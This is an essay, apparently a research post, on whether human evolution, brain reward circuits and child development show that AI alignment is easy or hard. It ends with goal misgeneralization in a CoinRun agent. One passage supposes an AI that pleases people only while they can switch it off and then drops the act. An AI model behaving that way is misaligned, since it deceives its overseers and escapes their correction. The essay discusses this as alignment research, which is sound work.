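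One reply to Cannell's post called his measure a "retcon", a word for rewriting the earlier parts of a story to fit the later ones. If you run a large search and then declare that its most extreme result was the goal, no result can count as misaligned. This is essentially Steiner's complaint about the bullet-hole. Cannell could answer that he had said what failure would look like. But in a footnote he also tells readers to be careful whenever they define peak fitness as anything other than the currently dominant species. Anyone who follows this advice will have to change the definition whenever humans score badly on it.

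The absence of ruins is also weak evidence for his view. A commenter pointed out that if species as intelligent as humans were very rare, we would find no ruins however often such species went wrong. We know of only one such species, and we don't yet know how it will turn out.

The size of the human population is also weak evidence about whether we care about our genes. TekhneMakre argued that humans develop technology for many reasons, that technology gives them power, and that a powerful species will have many members for a while. A species that cared only about comfort and music might also clear forests, cure diseases and grow to eight billion. TekhneMakre thought it better to look at what people do when they don't need power or resources for something else, and expected that behaviour to show little concern for fitness.

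Even on Cannell's reading, evolution gives only conditional grounds for optimism about AI. He thinks evolution succeeded partly because a large population averages out the odd goals of its members. He compares a single AI suddenly taking over the world to a medieval person seizing power by magic. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He accepted that such an AI takeover would be very dangerous, but he considers it unlikely.

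### What helped our ancestors

One of the 2022 objectors asked under Pope's post what human learning was aimed at. Someone proposed a less demanding target, which was to learn whatever contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, a sex drive, a fear of death and a taste for sugary and fatty foods. People do have these traits, so they seem to match the target quite well.

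Another commenter drew a discouraging lesson from this: "if alignment is too hard, then lower your aim". The ancestral desires are only rough substitutes for fitness and must sometimes have reduced it, so nobody would choose them as a target if fitness itself were available. Perhaps evolution produced them because producing a desire for fitness was too hard. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, and a failed attempt rarely threatened anything beyond itself. AI developers may not have these advantages.

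The rejoinder was that this is what we should expect. Fitness is a poor target for any learner because the results arrive rarely and often after the learner is dead, whereas food, sex, love and revenge provide frequent feedback during a person's life. An evolved creature should therefore expect its values to be easy to learn. The commenter concluded that evolution suggests alignment should be easy.

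Someone then brought up the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about humanity's very distant future, a concern nobody can have learned from frequent feedback. The reply was that such goals come from thousands of years of cultural development, and that developers can pass them on by training AIs to imitate human thought.

The rejoinder is a good argument about evolved creatures, because it predicts something about their values from how evolution works. It is much weaker as an argument about AI, because evolution can favour values that creatures learn easily, whereas developers want an AI to learn values they have already chosen. Even if those are human values, the fact that humans learn them doesn't show that they are easy for an AI to learn. Humans learn them with bodies that get hungry and reward circuits that evolved along with those values, which leaves open the original question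 of whether a learner without either would find them easy.

This target is also less independent than it looks, because the proposed list consists of things we already know people want. One could build a more independent list by working out from fossils and ancient climates what would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and including it even if nobody seems to care about it. That list might well include an overriding wish for grandchildren. But if no ancestor ever had such a wish, it never contributed to anyone's fitness, so the original definition leaves it out. A definition that counts only desires that arose and helped will naturally fit the creatures who inherited them.

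### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala rejects the pessimists' target for a different reason. He thinks that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection is for the trait itself. To show this, he imagines breeding moths for light colour. He starts with 100 moths: 36 have two copies of a "light" gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. He lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third.

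If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 light copies in the original population become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version has a fitness of 32.5. Sotala was breeding the moths for lightness, and these two numbers show how much he favoured it. It would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* takes a similar view. It examines four definitions of fitness, argues that each can be read as measuring the intensity of selection, and concludes that this is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

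In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. Sotala borrows an example from a textbook, in which bushes evolve trunks. The first few trees shade their neighbours and take their water, so trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and put so much energy into their trunks that they produce less fruit than the bushes did. Selection favoured trees at every step, but the plants' average fitness fell.

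Sotala also disputes the contraception example. People controlled family size long before modern methods existed, often by killing or neglecting infants. He cites anthropologists who recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births in an Ayoreo community in Bolivia. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work. So humans may have evolved to want small families in some conditions, and modern life may have brought those conditions back. In one survey he mentions, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. He concludes that people still mostly follow the desires that selection gave them, and that an AI trained for one constant goal might follow its trained desires even more closely.

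The LessWrong user leogao accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. In nature, the favoured colour is not chosen at random. Dark moths spread when they survive and reproduce better than light moths, and light moths spread when the opposite is true. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so they are closer to what selection is for than either colour is. Similarly, when a program is learning to play Go, a tactic may stop earning rewards once opponents learn to counter it, but the program was learning to win throughout.

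According to leogao, pessimists claim that humans' old desires began to have new consequences, not that humans suddenly acquired new desires. An AI might, for example, want to make tiny metal squiggles, and please people only because they can switch it off. When they no longer can, it will stop pleasing them without any change in what it wants.

Sotala replied by separating two versions of the pessimists' argument. He agreed that a goal, once created, persists whether or not it still serves the purpose it evolved for, and that we can't assume an AI will keep doing what we intended in new conditions. He rejected the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect an AI to depart catastrophically from what we intended by default.

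That seems a fair place to draw the line, but Sotala's own list of evolved desires is so long that it is hard to think of anything people do that would not fit it. He says that evolution gave humans desires for sex, children, art "and lots of other things too", and he traces computer games back to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence. If he had used evidence about past selection to draw up a shorter list, and only then looked at modern life, a good match would be much stronger evidence.

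### Gazelles and ice cream

Pessimists also use ice cream as an example. Our ancestors evolved to like foods such as honey and cooked gazelle, but we seek out ice cream, which didn't exist in their world. If we think of ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, behaviour in training completely failed to predict behaviour in deployment.

Pope argues, in a passage quoted in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, that this misdescribes what happened. The people who hunted gazelles and the people who buy ice cream are different people. They had similar reward circuits, but the first group grew up in a world where eating gazelle was rewarding and the second in one where eating ice cream was, so it is no surprise that the second group likes ice cream. Pope (2023) emphasises in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what animals learn during their lives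 is lost when their generation dies, so very little learning connects the two groups. For Pope, we are comparing two training runs with different data, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently in new conditions. The ice cream example shows only that a learner rewarded for doing something tends to do similar things again.

This is a strong objection to treating the human species as one learner. It is less convincing for contraception, since many of the first women to take the pill were already adults. Their brains had mostly developed before the pill was available, and they changed their behaviour once they could get it.

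Evolution produced a reward system that worked tolerably well in one environment but gave different results when it trained people in another. Even if Pope's objection holds, an AI developer who reuses a scoring method on new data could have the same problem. Pope advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions, but he says this isn't easy, because the reward functions in modern training are often learned and their creators don't know exactly what the functions reward.

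If we accept the objection, optimists also lose a piece of evidence. The similarity between modern people's desires and those of their ancestors would no longer show that values survive a change of environment, because each generation learned its values afresh.

### Choosing among the targets

| Proposed target | Do humans hit it? | How far is it independent of human values? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading one's own genes as widely as possible | Almost nobody tries to | Fully, since it follows from how selection works |
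| Large numbers of human gene copies | Yes, so far | We can count them, but Cannell proposed it knowing that humans are numerous |
| Whatever raised fitness in the ancestral environment | Mostly | Partly, since the usual list consists of known human desires |
| The traits that selection favoured in humans | Mostly | Partly, for the same reason |

Humans do badly by the most independent of these standards and well by the others. This seems to support the pessimists, but a pessimist who wants to show that human learning failed can search for a standard that people don't meet, just as an optimist can search for one that people do meet.

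Pessimists can partly defend their use of inclusive fitness, because biologists introduced it in the 1960s for their own purposes, not to make humans look misaligned. But it comes in several versions, and pessimists still have to pick one. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, a comment on the debate, says that pessimists usually take it to mean the fitness of all genes for all time, and that the standard examples are far weaker evidence on other readings. A comment in the discussion *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own* shows how much the choice of period matters. Viruses spend more of their time replicating than we do, but humans who settled the galaxy might one day make far more copies than any virus could.

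We also have to decide what counts as a copy. One commenter under Cannell's post observed that the history of life so far is consistent with evolution favouring only copies made of actual DNA, and equally consistent with it also favouring DNA in accurate simulations, or anything else that does the same job. If people ever moved their minds onto computers, they would score zero by the first standard and might do extremely well by the others. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI, the more pessimistic speaker asks why people would bother to keep DNA if another format suited them better. The pessimist would see this as a clear case of minds abandoning the target, but it is one only if we have already decided that copies must be made of DNA.

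Independence isn't enough, because a standard can be independent without being anyone's aim. We can compare a river's course with the shortest route to the sea, but a winding river hasn't failed at anything. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* says that natural selection is "just what's happening", so nobody can be misaligned with it. By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre had partly come round to this view, thinking it made little sense to credit evolution with a utility function (a consistent set of goals) because evolution doesn't plan ahead.

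The pessimists' argument doesn't require evolution to have had an aim. TekhneMakre's more careful claim was that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to get something else. This is true of humans, and it shows that such a mismatch is possible, much as the existence argument shows that some process can produce minds that care about others. It doesn't show how likely a mismatch is when people train an AI.

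The commenter who raised the question about DNA made a similar distinction. Nearly everyone agrees that a learner can come to want what its training rewarded, but won't necessarily do so. People disagree about how often training fails badly when nobody takes special precautions. The commenter refused to give a general figure without knowing how the learner works, but guessed about 50% for the kind of AI they expected. They didn't base the guess on evolution, which they thought was too different from AI training to be useful evidence.

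### Human values as evolved preferences

A more recent proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, is about AIs that already want to learn what people value but need a definition of human values. It suggests telling them that human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as a social species, such as a liking for parks, comfortable temperatures and honesty. The author argues that this definition points AIs to an existing science, which tries to explain why people have these preferences and when the preferences are likely to mislead people.

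This definition can serve as a goal for AI even if evolution had no aim, since people can give an AI whatever target they like. The tautology objection matters only if someone uses the same definition to claim that human learning succeeded. Even that claim wouldn't be entirely circular, because people can learn values that their evolved preferences alone would hardly lead us to expect, as a monk does when he takes a vow of celibacy. But the definition is loose, which makes it easy to satisfy. The author says that evolved moral intuitions give clear answers to some questions, such as whether AIs should kill everyone, and leave many others open.

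The definition is also only as independent as the research behind it. The author admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible "just-so" hypotheses, which are easier to propose than to test. A researcher who already knows that people like flowers can probably think of a way flowers helped our ancestors, and would have found a different explanation if people had hated them. Fairness is a better case. Researchers have reported a sense of fairness in several primate species that live in groups larger than close family. A biologist who knew only about those species could have predicted that humans would value fairness too, and that prediction could have turned out to be wrong.

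A critic in the comments doubted that evolved preferences are safe to copy, because they include ambition and a desire to dominate others, and are more likely to favour one's own tribe than humanity as a whole. The author agreed that an AI shouldn't simply copy them, since it ought to protect human lives without having a survival instinct of its own. But if people have to decide which evolved preferences an AI should share and which it should only take into account, they need some other standard.

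The same problem arises when evolved preferences no longer suit the world people live in. We evolved to like sugar and fat, which now make many people ill. An AI could respect that craving, or the tastes we would have if we had evolved in a world full of cheap food. The author says that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle this choice, and suggests that the AI work out with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, but this again relies on human judgement to set the target.

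## Evidence from the brain and from child development

Evolutionary theory supplies several possible targets for human learning but no agreed way to choose between them. The brain looks more promising, because the innate reward system is physical and neuroscientists can examine it without first deciding what evolution selected for. If they could identify the target from the system's wiring, optimists would have one that they hadn't copied from human behaviour.

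### Noosphere89's mechanism

Noosphere89 answered the tautology objection with an account of how a brain acquires its values. Genes give a child a weak prior, for instance a slight bias against killing members of its own group to gain power. The innate reward system scores the child's actions and so builds a model of which actions to prefer. A learning rule, which Noosphere89 thinks resembles the methods developers use to train AI systems, then adjusts the connections in the brain to improve the score. By about age 25, the person is firmly attached to whatever the reward system promotes.

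Noosphere89's account isn't a tautology, because it would fail if removing the reward system left a person's values unchanged. Nobody can run that experiment on people, but Zhou and Palmiter ran a fairly similar one on mice in 1995. They bred mice whose neurons could not make dopamine, a chemical that carries much of the brain's reward signalling. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved or ate, and they died unless the researchers gave them a drug that restored the dopamine. Movement also depends on dopamine, so we can't attribute all of this to a loss of motivation. Still, the result is what we would expect from the account.

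The commenter who made the tautology objection could accept all of this and still reply that a system can tend to produce x without aiming at x. The mouse evidence shows that dopamine is necessary for an animal to seek food, but not that the reward system aims at food-seeking, let alone that the human reward system aims at empathy.

The weak prior also makes it hard to identify a target for learning. Noosphere89 took the idea of this prior from *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, which imagines developers who want an AI to value trees but can't know before training which circuits will hold that concept. Genes are in the same position, and if they specify so little about what a person should value, they give us very little evidence of a target. If they specified the values in full, we could identify the target easily, but learning would have hardly anything left to do,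 and its success would tell developers little about training.

Some critics think that genes specify a good deal about our values. *The heritability of human values* objects that shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of value formation, revives a nearly "Blank Slate" view of the mind. Accepting a few inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar, doesn't answer this objection, because even the most radical behaviourists of the 1920s accepted those. Behaviour geneticists can cite twin studies, which regularly find that genetic differences account for a substantial part of the differences between people. But heritability is the share of the variation between people that is due to genetic differences, so if everyone had exactly the same concern for their children, its heritability would be undefined, however the concern arose. Twin studies therefore can't show how fully genes specify the values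 that nearly everyone shares, which are the ones Noosphere89 relies on.

### What the environment supplies free

The commenter also doubted that any system inside the brain aims at the whole of what people end up valuing. If the environment reliably supplies part of a useful trait, there is no selection pressure to encode that part in the genes or to preserve it there. The commenter compared this to sailing: "If you want to sail quickly, you take advantage of the currents."

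Vitamin C is an example from outside psychology. Most mammals make their own, but our distant ancestors lost the ability, probably because their food contained so much of it that the mutation did them no harm. People still need the vitamin, and sailors on long voyages without fresh food fell ill for lack of it. A biologist who studied only the genes and enzymes involved would find that the human body can't make vitamin C, and might never guess that people need it.

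Genes may likewise specify only the parts of kindness that an ordinary childhood doesn't supply, with parents, playmates and neighbours providing the rest. Even an exact copy of the human reward system would then lack some of what makes people kind. This is a problem for Pope and Belrose's claim that we are the innate reward system of an AI, since we would also have to provide what a child gets from family and community.

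Noosphere89 thought this showed that the real disagreement was about where values come from and how easily someone can specify them. Noosphere89 believed they come mostly from the genome and the learning process, and a little from the environment. The commenter called that a side issue, and claimed only that the genome and the learning process don't settle *everything*, which would be true even if they settled 98%. Whatever the proportion, we would still be inferring both the aim and the result from behaviour.

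The commenter is right that the origin of values doesn't affect the logic of the objection, but it does affect what anyone could learn from the brain. If the genome and the learning process determine nearly all of a person's values, someone who understood both could say what a person is likely to value without having met any people.

### The anthropologist and the wiring diagram

Belrose's imagined anthropologist of 100,000 years ago had already seen people being kind and vengeful when she predicted that they would go on being so. The story would describe a proper test if she had never met a human. Suppose she has only a complete wiring diagram of a newborn's hypothalamus and brainstem, and a description of the world in which the child will grow up. She writes down what humans will care about as adults, and only then meets some. Her list could be badly wrong, so if it turns out to be right,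 nobody can say she copied it from the result.

This would break the circle, but it matters what she writes down. If she lists what people will probably come to care about and gets it right, she has an excellent theory of human development, and an AI developer would learn a great deal from it. But a correct forecast doesn't show that the values people learned match a target.

She could instead list what the circuits reward most strongly and ask whether people pursue it. This is a real test because people could fail it, and they probably do. The strongest rewards a human brain can receive may well come from drugs or electrodes, and most people who have heard of these stay away from them. Optimists might be glad of this failure, because if people did pursue the strongest rewards, nobody would recommend human learning as a model for AI.

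Optimists could reply that she should look at the purpose of the rewards. On this reading, the purpose of the pleasure of sweetness is to get calories, so someone who prefers fruit to heroin is closer to the target. But a reward's purpose depends on why natural selection favoured it, so she would again have to choose among evolutionary targets.

The anthropologist might do fairly well with hunger. Fat cells release the hormone leptin into the blood, and certain neurons in the hypothalamus respond to it. By tracing these connections, she could work out that the circuit tracks the body's energy stores and predict that the animal will look for food when they run low. She could then recognise severe obesity as a failure of this system, because her standard would come from the chemistry and not from what most people weigh. But the scientists who found leptin in 1994 didn't work from the circuitry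 alone. They started by asking why a certain strain of mice became extremely fat. Nobody has traced a comparable path from a measurable substance in the body to a circuit for kindness.

### Byrnes's search for the social circuits

Steven Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out what such a circuit would be like. In a comment to Noosphere89, he guessed that the part of the reward system behind compassion and norm-following consists of "maybe hundreds of lines of code", and added that nobody knows what they are. He agrees with the optimists that the mechanism is small, but would feel better if someone had found it. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly argues that researchers studying learning in general have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about which training signals should drive the learning, and that the brain may contain many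 specialised ones.

Byrnes has to explain how circuits built by genes can respond to concepts that a person learns later. The May 2026 version of his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls this a "symbol grounding problem". When a man realises that a colleague has insulted him, his brain enters a learned pattern of activity, and that pattern has to trigger an inborn reaction even though nothing labels the pattern as an insult. Byrnes's tentative answer combines simple visual detectors in the midbrain, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that redirect attention and change how fast the brain learns.

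Byrnes gives a simpler example in *Social drives 1* (2025). Genes can build a detector for a large spider in a person's field of view, but they can't build one for the belief that a spider is somewhere behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, the person would soon learn to close her eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises both before and after it issues the reward signal. The thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one closely enough to be punishing in itself, so the fear lasts. He thinks people can feel for a friend in another country for the same reason.

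His theory centres on a hypothetical "compassion / spite circuit", which gives different rewards depending on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| The other person is | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
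| An enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

This circuit would reward cruelty as readily as kindness, depending on how it classifies the other person. You can also fail to sympathise with a friend because you aren't paying attention to them, see them as unimportant, or wrongly believe that they are fine. And because their suffering is unpleasant to you, you have an incentive to look away, which would explain why so many participants in the "moral wiggle room" experiment did not press the button. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suspects they do so partly because they enjoy imagining that others will admire their compassion.

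Byrnes calls some of these cases "false negatives", such as indifference to the suffering of slaves, and others "false positives", such as serious concern for the welfare of teddy bears. These labels depend on a moral judgement about whom we *should* care about. Nothing in the circuit as he describes it makes the slave owner's indifference a malfunction. So even with a detailed theory of the mechanism, we need a separate standard to call a case a success or a failure.

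The theory is also not yet independent of behaviour. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, the neuron groups for friend and enemy are "not yet known to science". He infers them by analogy with hunger, where one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. In the same discussion, a reader asked how a desire for approval could explain why people ever began to punish others for breaking harmless norms, such as fashion norms. In reply, Byrnes added a step in which people who make your life worse start to register as enemies, through a mechanism he hadn't worked out in detail. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it fits the circuit to behaviour he already knows about, so we can't yet use the circuit to check whether that behaviour hit its target.

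Byrnes has noticed this difficulty himself. In a LessWrong exchange, he discussed whether the approval reward makes people want social status exactly or only something that overlaps with it, and he wondered whether the question had a definite answer. He suggested that we may have formed our idea of status by looking at what people pursue, which he called "painting the target around the arrow".

Byrnes's account of sympathy in that exchange bears on Noosphere89's claim that the reward system could instil almost any value. He thinks sympathy works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, which lets a reward spread from one to the other. He doubts that this would work for arbitrary concepts, and says it wouldn't for inclusive genetic fitness. If he is right, the same mechanism could not instil just any value, and empathy may be unusually easy to instil in a creature that has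 feelings of its own.

UCLA Health's *Study mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* describes research in which mice released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, often called the brain's reward centre, both when they comforted another mouse and when they cared for their young. Another brain region, the MPOA, was also involved in both behaviours. The researchers conclude that helping between adults may have evolved from older circuits for parenting. This is good evidence about the mechanism but not about its function, because we could describe comforting adults as either a proper use of the parenting circuit or a misfire of it, and the same dopamine release would fit both descriptions.

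### What babies prefer

We can also find out what people start with by testing them before they have learned much. If babies turned out to have moral preferences, we could treat those as a target of sorts and ask whether adults live up to them.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported apparent evidence of such preferences in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). They showed babies a wooden shape with large eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. In some scenes another shape pushed it up from behind, and in others a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then let each baby choose between the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies, who saw the same pushes applied to an object that didn't seem alive, showed no preference, which suggested that the first group cared about the helping and not just the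 upward movement.

Other laboratories had mixed results. One team, which had detailed advice from Hamlin, showed animated films to 32 slightly older infants, and 16 chose the helper. To settle the matter, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together, having fixed the procedure and analysis in advance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that they tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, of whom 567 met the conditions for inclusion. Only 49.34% of those who saw the social scenes preferred the helper, compared with 93% in the original experiment and the 50% we would expect if the babies had chosen at random.

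Despite the large study's result, babies may have moral preferences that its scene fails to bring out, or they may develop them later. Warneken and Tomasello found in 2006 that 22 of 24 toddlers aged 18 months helped an adult stranger with at least one simple task, such as picking up something he had dropped. But by 18 months a child has received a lot of help and praise, so we can't tell how much of this helpfulness was inborn.

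Even if the 2007 result had held up, it would have given optimists little evidence about which values human learning is aimed at. A baby may prefer the helper only because it has noticed who is likely to be useful, and a thoroughly selfish baby would make the same choice. A preference at six months also need not be what later learning is aimed at. Babies prefer faces of the kind they see most often, and few people would say that a child who outgrows this preference has failed to develop properly. The helper experiment also doesn't show a mechanism for learning values.

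### Children raised without families

If evolution leaves part of our values to the environment, children who grow up without the usual environment should develop differently. The Romanian orphanages of the 1980s deprived thousands of children of that environment. Many spent their first months or years confined to cots, with little food and hardly any individual attention. After the government fell in 1989, families abroad adopted some of them.

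Researchers followed 165 of the Romanian children adopted into British families before the age of 43 months, and compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain who had never suffered such deprivation. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported the results into young adulthood in 2017. The 67 Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. The 98 who had spent longer there continued to have more symptoms of autism, more trouble with attention, and more disinhibited social engagement, which in a small child can mean walking off happily with a stranger. Their early delays in cognitive development had largely disappeared by adulthood, but their social difficulties had not. About a fifth of these 98 had no problems at any assessment.

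This study couldn't rule out that families had chosen healthier children, or that the children who stayed longest in the institutions had been different from the start. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided that problem by randomly assigning 136 institutionalised children either to foster care or to the care they would otherwise have received. Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, the children who had lived in institutions showed more callous and unemotional traits than children who never had. Among the boys, those sent to foster families showed fewer of these traits than those who were not. These traits are closer to a measure of values than attention or friendliness is, because they include a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings.

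These results count against Noosphere89's view that the environment gives only "a little help". The adopted children presumably had much the same genes and the same kind of reward system as anyone else, and many had loving homes from the age of two or three, yet some of the effects of neglect lasted for decades. Noosphere89 could answer that such severe neglect damages the brain, perhaps including the reward system. That may well be true, but it would also show that the reward system needs certain surroundings to develop normally, much as the body needs fruit.

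An optimist could also point out that most children never experience such deprivation, and that a fair number of those who did still turned out well, which is some evidence that development is robust. But a developer would want to know which parts of an ordinary childhood produce good outcomes, and this is hard to learn from the orphanages because they deprived children of almost everything at once.

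The studies also don't establish what human learning was aimed at. Researchers chose callousness and disinhibition as outcomes because doctors regard them as problems, and doctors do so partly because these traits are unusual and cause trouble for families. The Romanian evidence shows part of a mechanism, in that early care affects how much some people later feel for others, but it doesn't show whether human learning was aimed at that feeling.

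### Stimulating the reward system directly

The most direct experiments deliver rewards straight to the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. With the electrode in certain regions, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. That rat almost stopped pressing when the experimenters turned the current off. In later experiments, some hungry rats pressed a lever for stimulation when they could have pressed another one for food.

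Doctors have seen similar behaviour in a few patients. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she used it throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family and developing a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath used brain stimulation to try to make a young gay man heterosexual, and reported success. Few doctors today would defend his aim or method, and a single case with no comparison is very weak evidence.

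Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide evidence from many more people. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and some of the drugs, called dopamine agonists, imitate dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) checked 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1% of patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the others. Patients weren't assigned to the drugs at random, but doctors have often seen the compulsions fade after reducing the dose, so the drugs are probably responsible for much of the difference.

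All of this supports Noosphere89's claim that reward signals shape what people pursue. But it fits badly with the last step of the account, in which a person's values have settled by 25. Most people with Parkinson's are over 60, and some began gambling away their savings within months of starting a new drug. Byrnes's theory explains this better. He holds that the brain never stops learning, and that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. If so, human values are stable partly because the reward system hardly changes during most people's lives. Developers couldn't count on an AI to keep its values if something altered what it was rewarded for.

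Stimulation experiments do reveal one target, what the circuits respond to, and they show that an animal can score extremely well on it while starving. The woman with the electrode is a harder case. Her reward system drove her to use the dial, but she also asked her family to take it away, so something other than the current reward was still influencing her. We could say that the reward system failed to control her fully, or that whatever she had learned before the operation succeeded. Even a complete recording of her brain signals would not have shown which description was right, because that depends on what we think she was supposed to want.

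### What the existence argument can support

Nobody has yet identified the aim of human learning by studying the brain. The existence argument doesn't depend on doing so, because researchers can study the process that leads people to care about others regardless of why it evolved.

Turner and Pope make the point with a story in which an alien visitor says its people solved the alignment problem long ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them with fairly crude reward signals, and some ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for smarter minds or other designs, but it offers to leave a few billion of the computers behind. The computers stand for human beings, and Turner and Pope think that finding out how these computers work should be the top priority of many alignment researchers.

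In a footnote, they admit that the story differs from real life in that the aliens apparently meant to produce these values, whereas evolution has no intentions. They are right that this doesn't affect their main point. We could learn just as much from the computers if the aliens had been trying to build something else. The success argument depends on the aliens' intention, so the tautology objection defeats that argument but not this one.

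But the existence argument can't show how hard it will be to produce a mind that cares about others on purpose. To use invented numbers, suppose someone who had never heard of humans gave a probability of 0.2 to the view that no process can produce such a mind, 0.5 to the view that it is possible but hard to do on purpose, and 0.3 to the view that it is easy. She then learns that humans exist, which rules out the first view. If one such species is about as likely to exist on either remaining view, their probabilities rise to about 0.63 and 0.37, and the odds of hard to easy stay at five to three. The rest of us already knew that humans exist, so we had ruled out the first view before the debate began.

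The history of flight shows that knowing something is possible doesn't make it easy. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built a working aeroplane. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips, and he thought a machine should do the same. But he couldn't see how to make a wing do it until he happened to twist a cardboard box that had held an inner tube. He had learned what to aim for from birds, but he still had to invent the method. One sceptic commenting on Turner and Pope's essay compared their argument to saying that nuclear forces contain a wealth of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't explain how to build a reactor. A defender replied that physicists have tried very hard to tap nuclear energy, while hardly anyone has tried to learn about alignment from how humans form their values. That is a good reason to do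 the research, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed.

A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* raised a different doubt, that the process that produced human values wasn't designed to produce them and just happened to do so. The commenter would expect a gun that has fired one bullet to be able to fire another, but added, "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first". This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to get the same values by roughly repeating the process. It works less well against Turner and Pope, who want to understand the process well enough to control which values it produces. They say they would like to be able to adjust it so that an AI cared about diamonds, pressing green buttons, or people.

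If concern for others had evolved many times, that would tell us something about how hard it is to produce. Wings evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that flight isn't very hard for natural selection to reach. Parental care has also evolved in many different groups of animals. If helping between adults grew out of parenting, as the mouse researchers think, then wider kindness may have been a fairly small step for mammals. But the step would have been small because mammals already had circuits for looking after their young, and an AI has no such circuits to extend.

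### Caring about the weak

The existence argument also needs an example of the right kind. Developers worry about AIs that may become far more powerful than people, but humans mostly show concern for others who are about as powerful as themselves. One reader commented under Turner and Pope's essay that we aren't very well aligned with animals. The reader also wouldn't expect much kindness from a person who had held total power since birth and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the opposition. Under *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a commenter called Joe similarly asked whether human kindness is stable only because people evolved, and still live, among many others of roughly equal power. The post's author found the question interesting but hadn't yet given it much thought.

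Byrnes's theory somewhat supports the worry. He proposes that the strength of our sympathy depends on how much physiological arousal we feel when we see the other person, which roughly corresponds to how important they seem. A mind that worked the same way might feel very little for beings that could neither help nor harm it.

A vegan replied that some people do care about much weaker beings for their own sake, and that researchers should find out how this happens. The vegan added that developers need to align one artificial mind, so they can model it on the kindest people instead of the average human. Another reader made a similar point about flight. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for machines that lift hundreds of tons, even though no bird can lift one ton.

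This reply is sound, but its example is inexact. An existence argument needs only one example, so it doesn't matter that vegans are a minority, whereas the success argument would have to count everyone else as a failure. Vegans have some power over farm animals, mainly through what they buy, but other people can praise, criticise and restrain them. No vegan has had the kind of power that the first reader described.

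People can also care about a weaker being without letting it have what it wants. Byrnes points out that sympathy alone would push us to slip harmless antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and he thinks we refrain mostly because we want the friend's approval. People seldom need their pets' approval as much. Someone who loves her cat may have it neutered, keep it indoors and decide when it should die, all out of concern for its welfare. If researchers gave a powerful AI the same feelings towards us, it would care about us, but most people would still want something better.

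## Evidence from trained AI systems

Before training a model, AI developers usually write down what they want from it, which nobody did for human learning. They choose a reward, draft a set of rules, or publish a long description of how the model should behave. They can then test the trained model and find that it doesn't match. The result could have differed from the target, which isn't true of most targets proposed for humans, so the machine-learning evidence that Noosphere89 appealed to is worth examining closely.

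### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned points only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran straight past it to the end. It still dodged the enemies, so it hadn't lost its skill, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the coin.

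Without a baseline, a failure like this can easily be mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since a character crossing the level will sometimes bump into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

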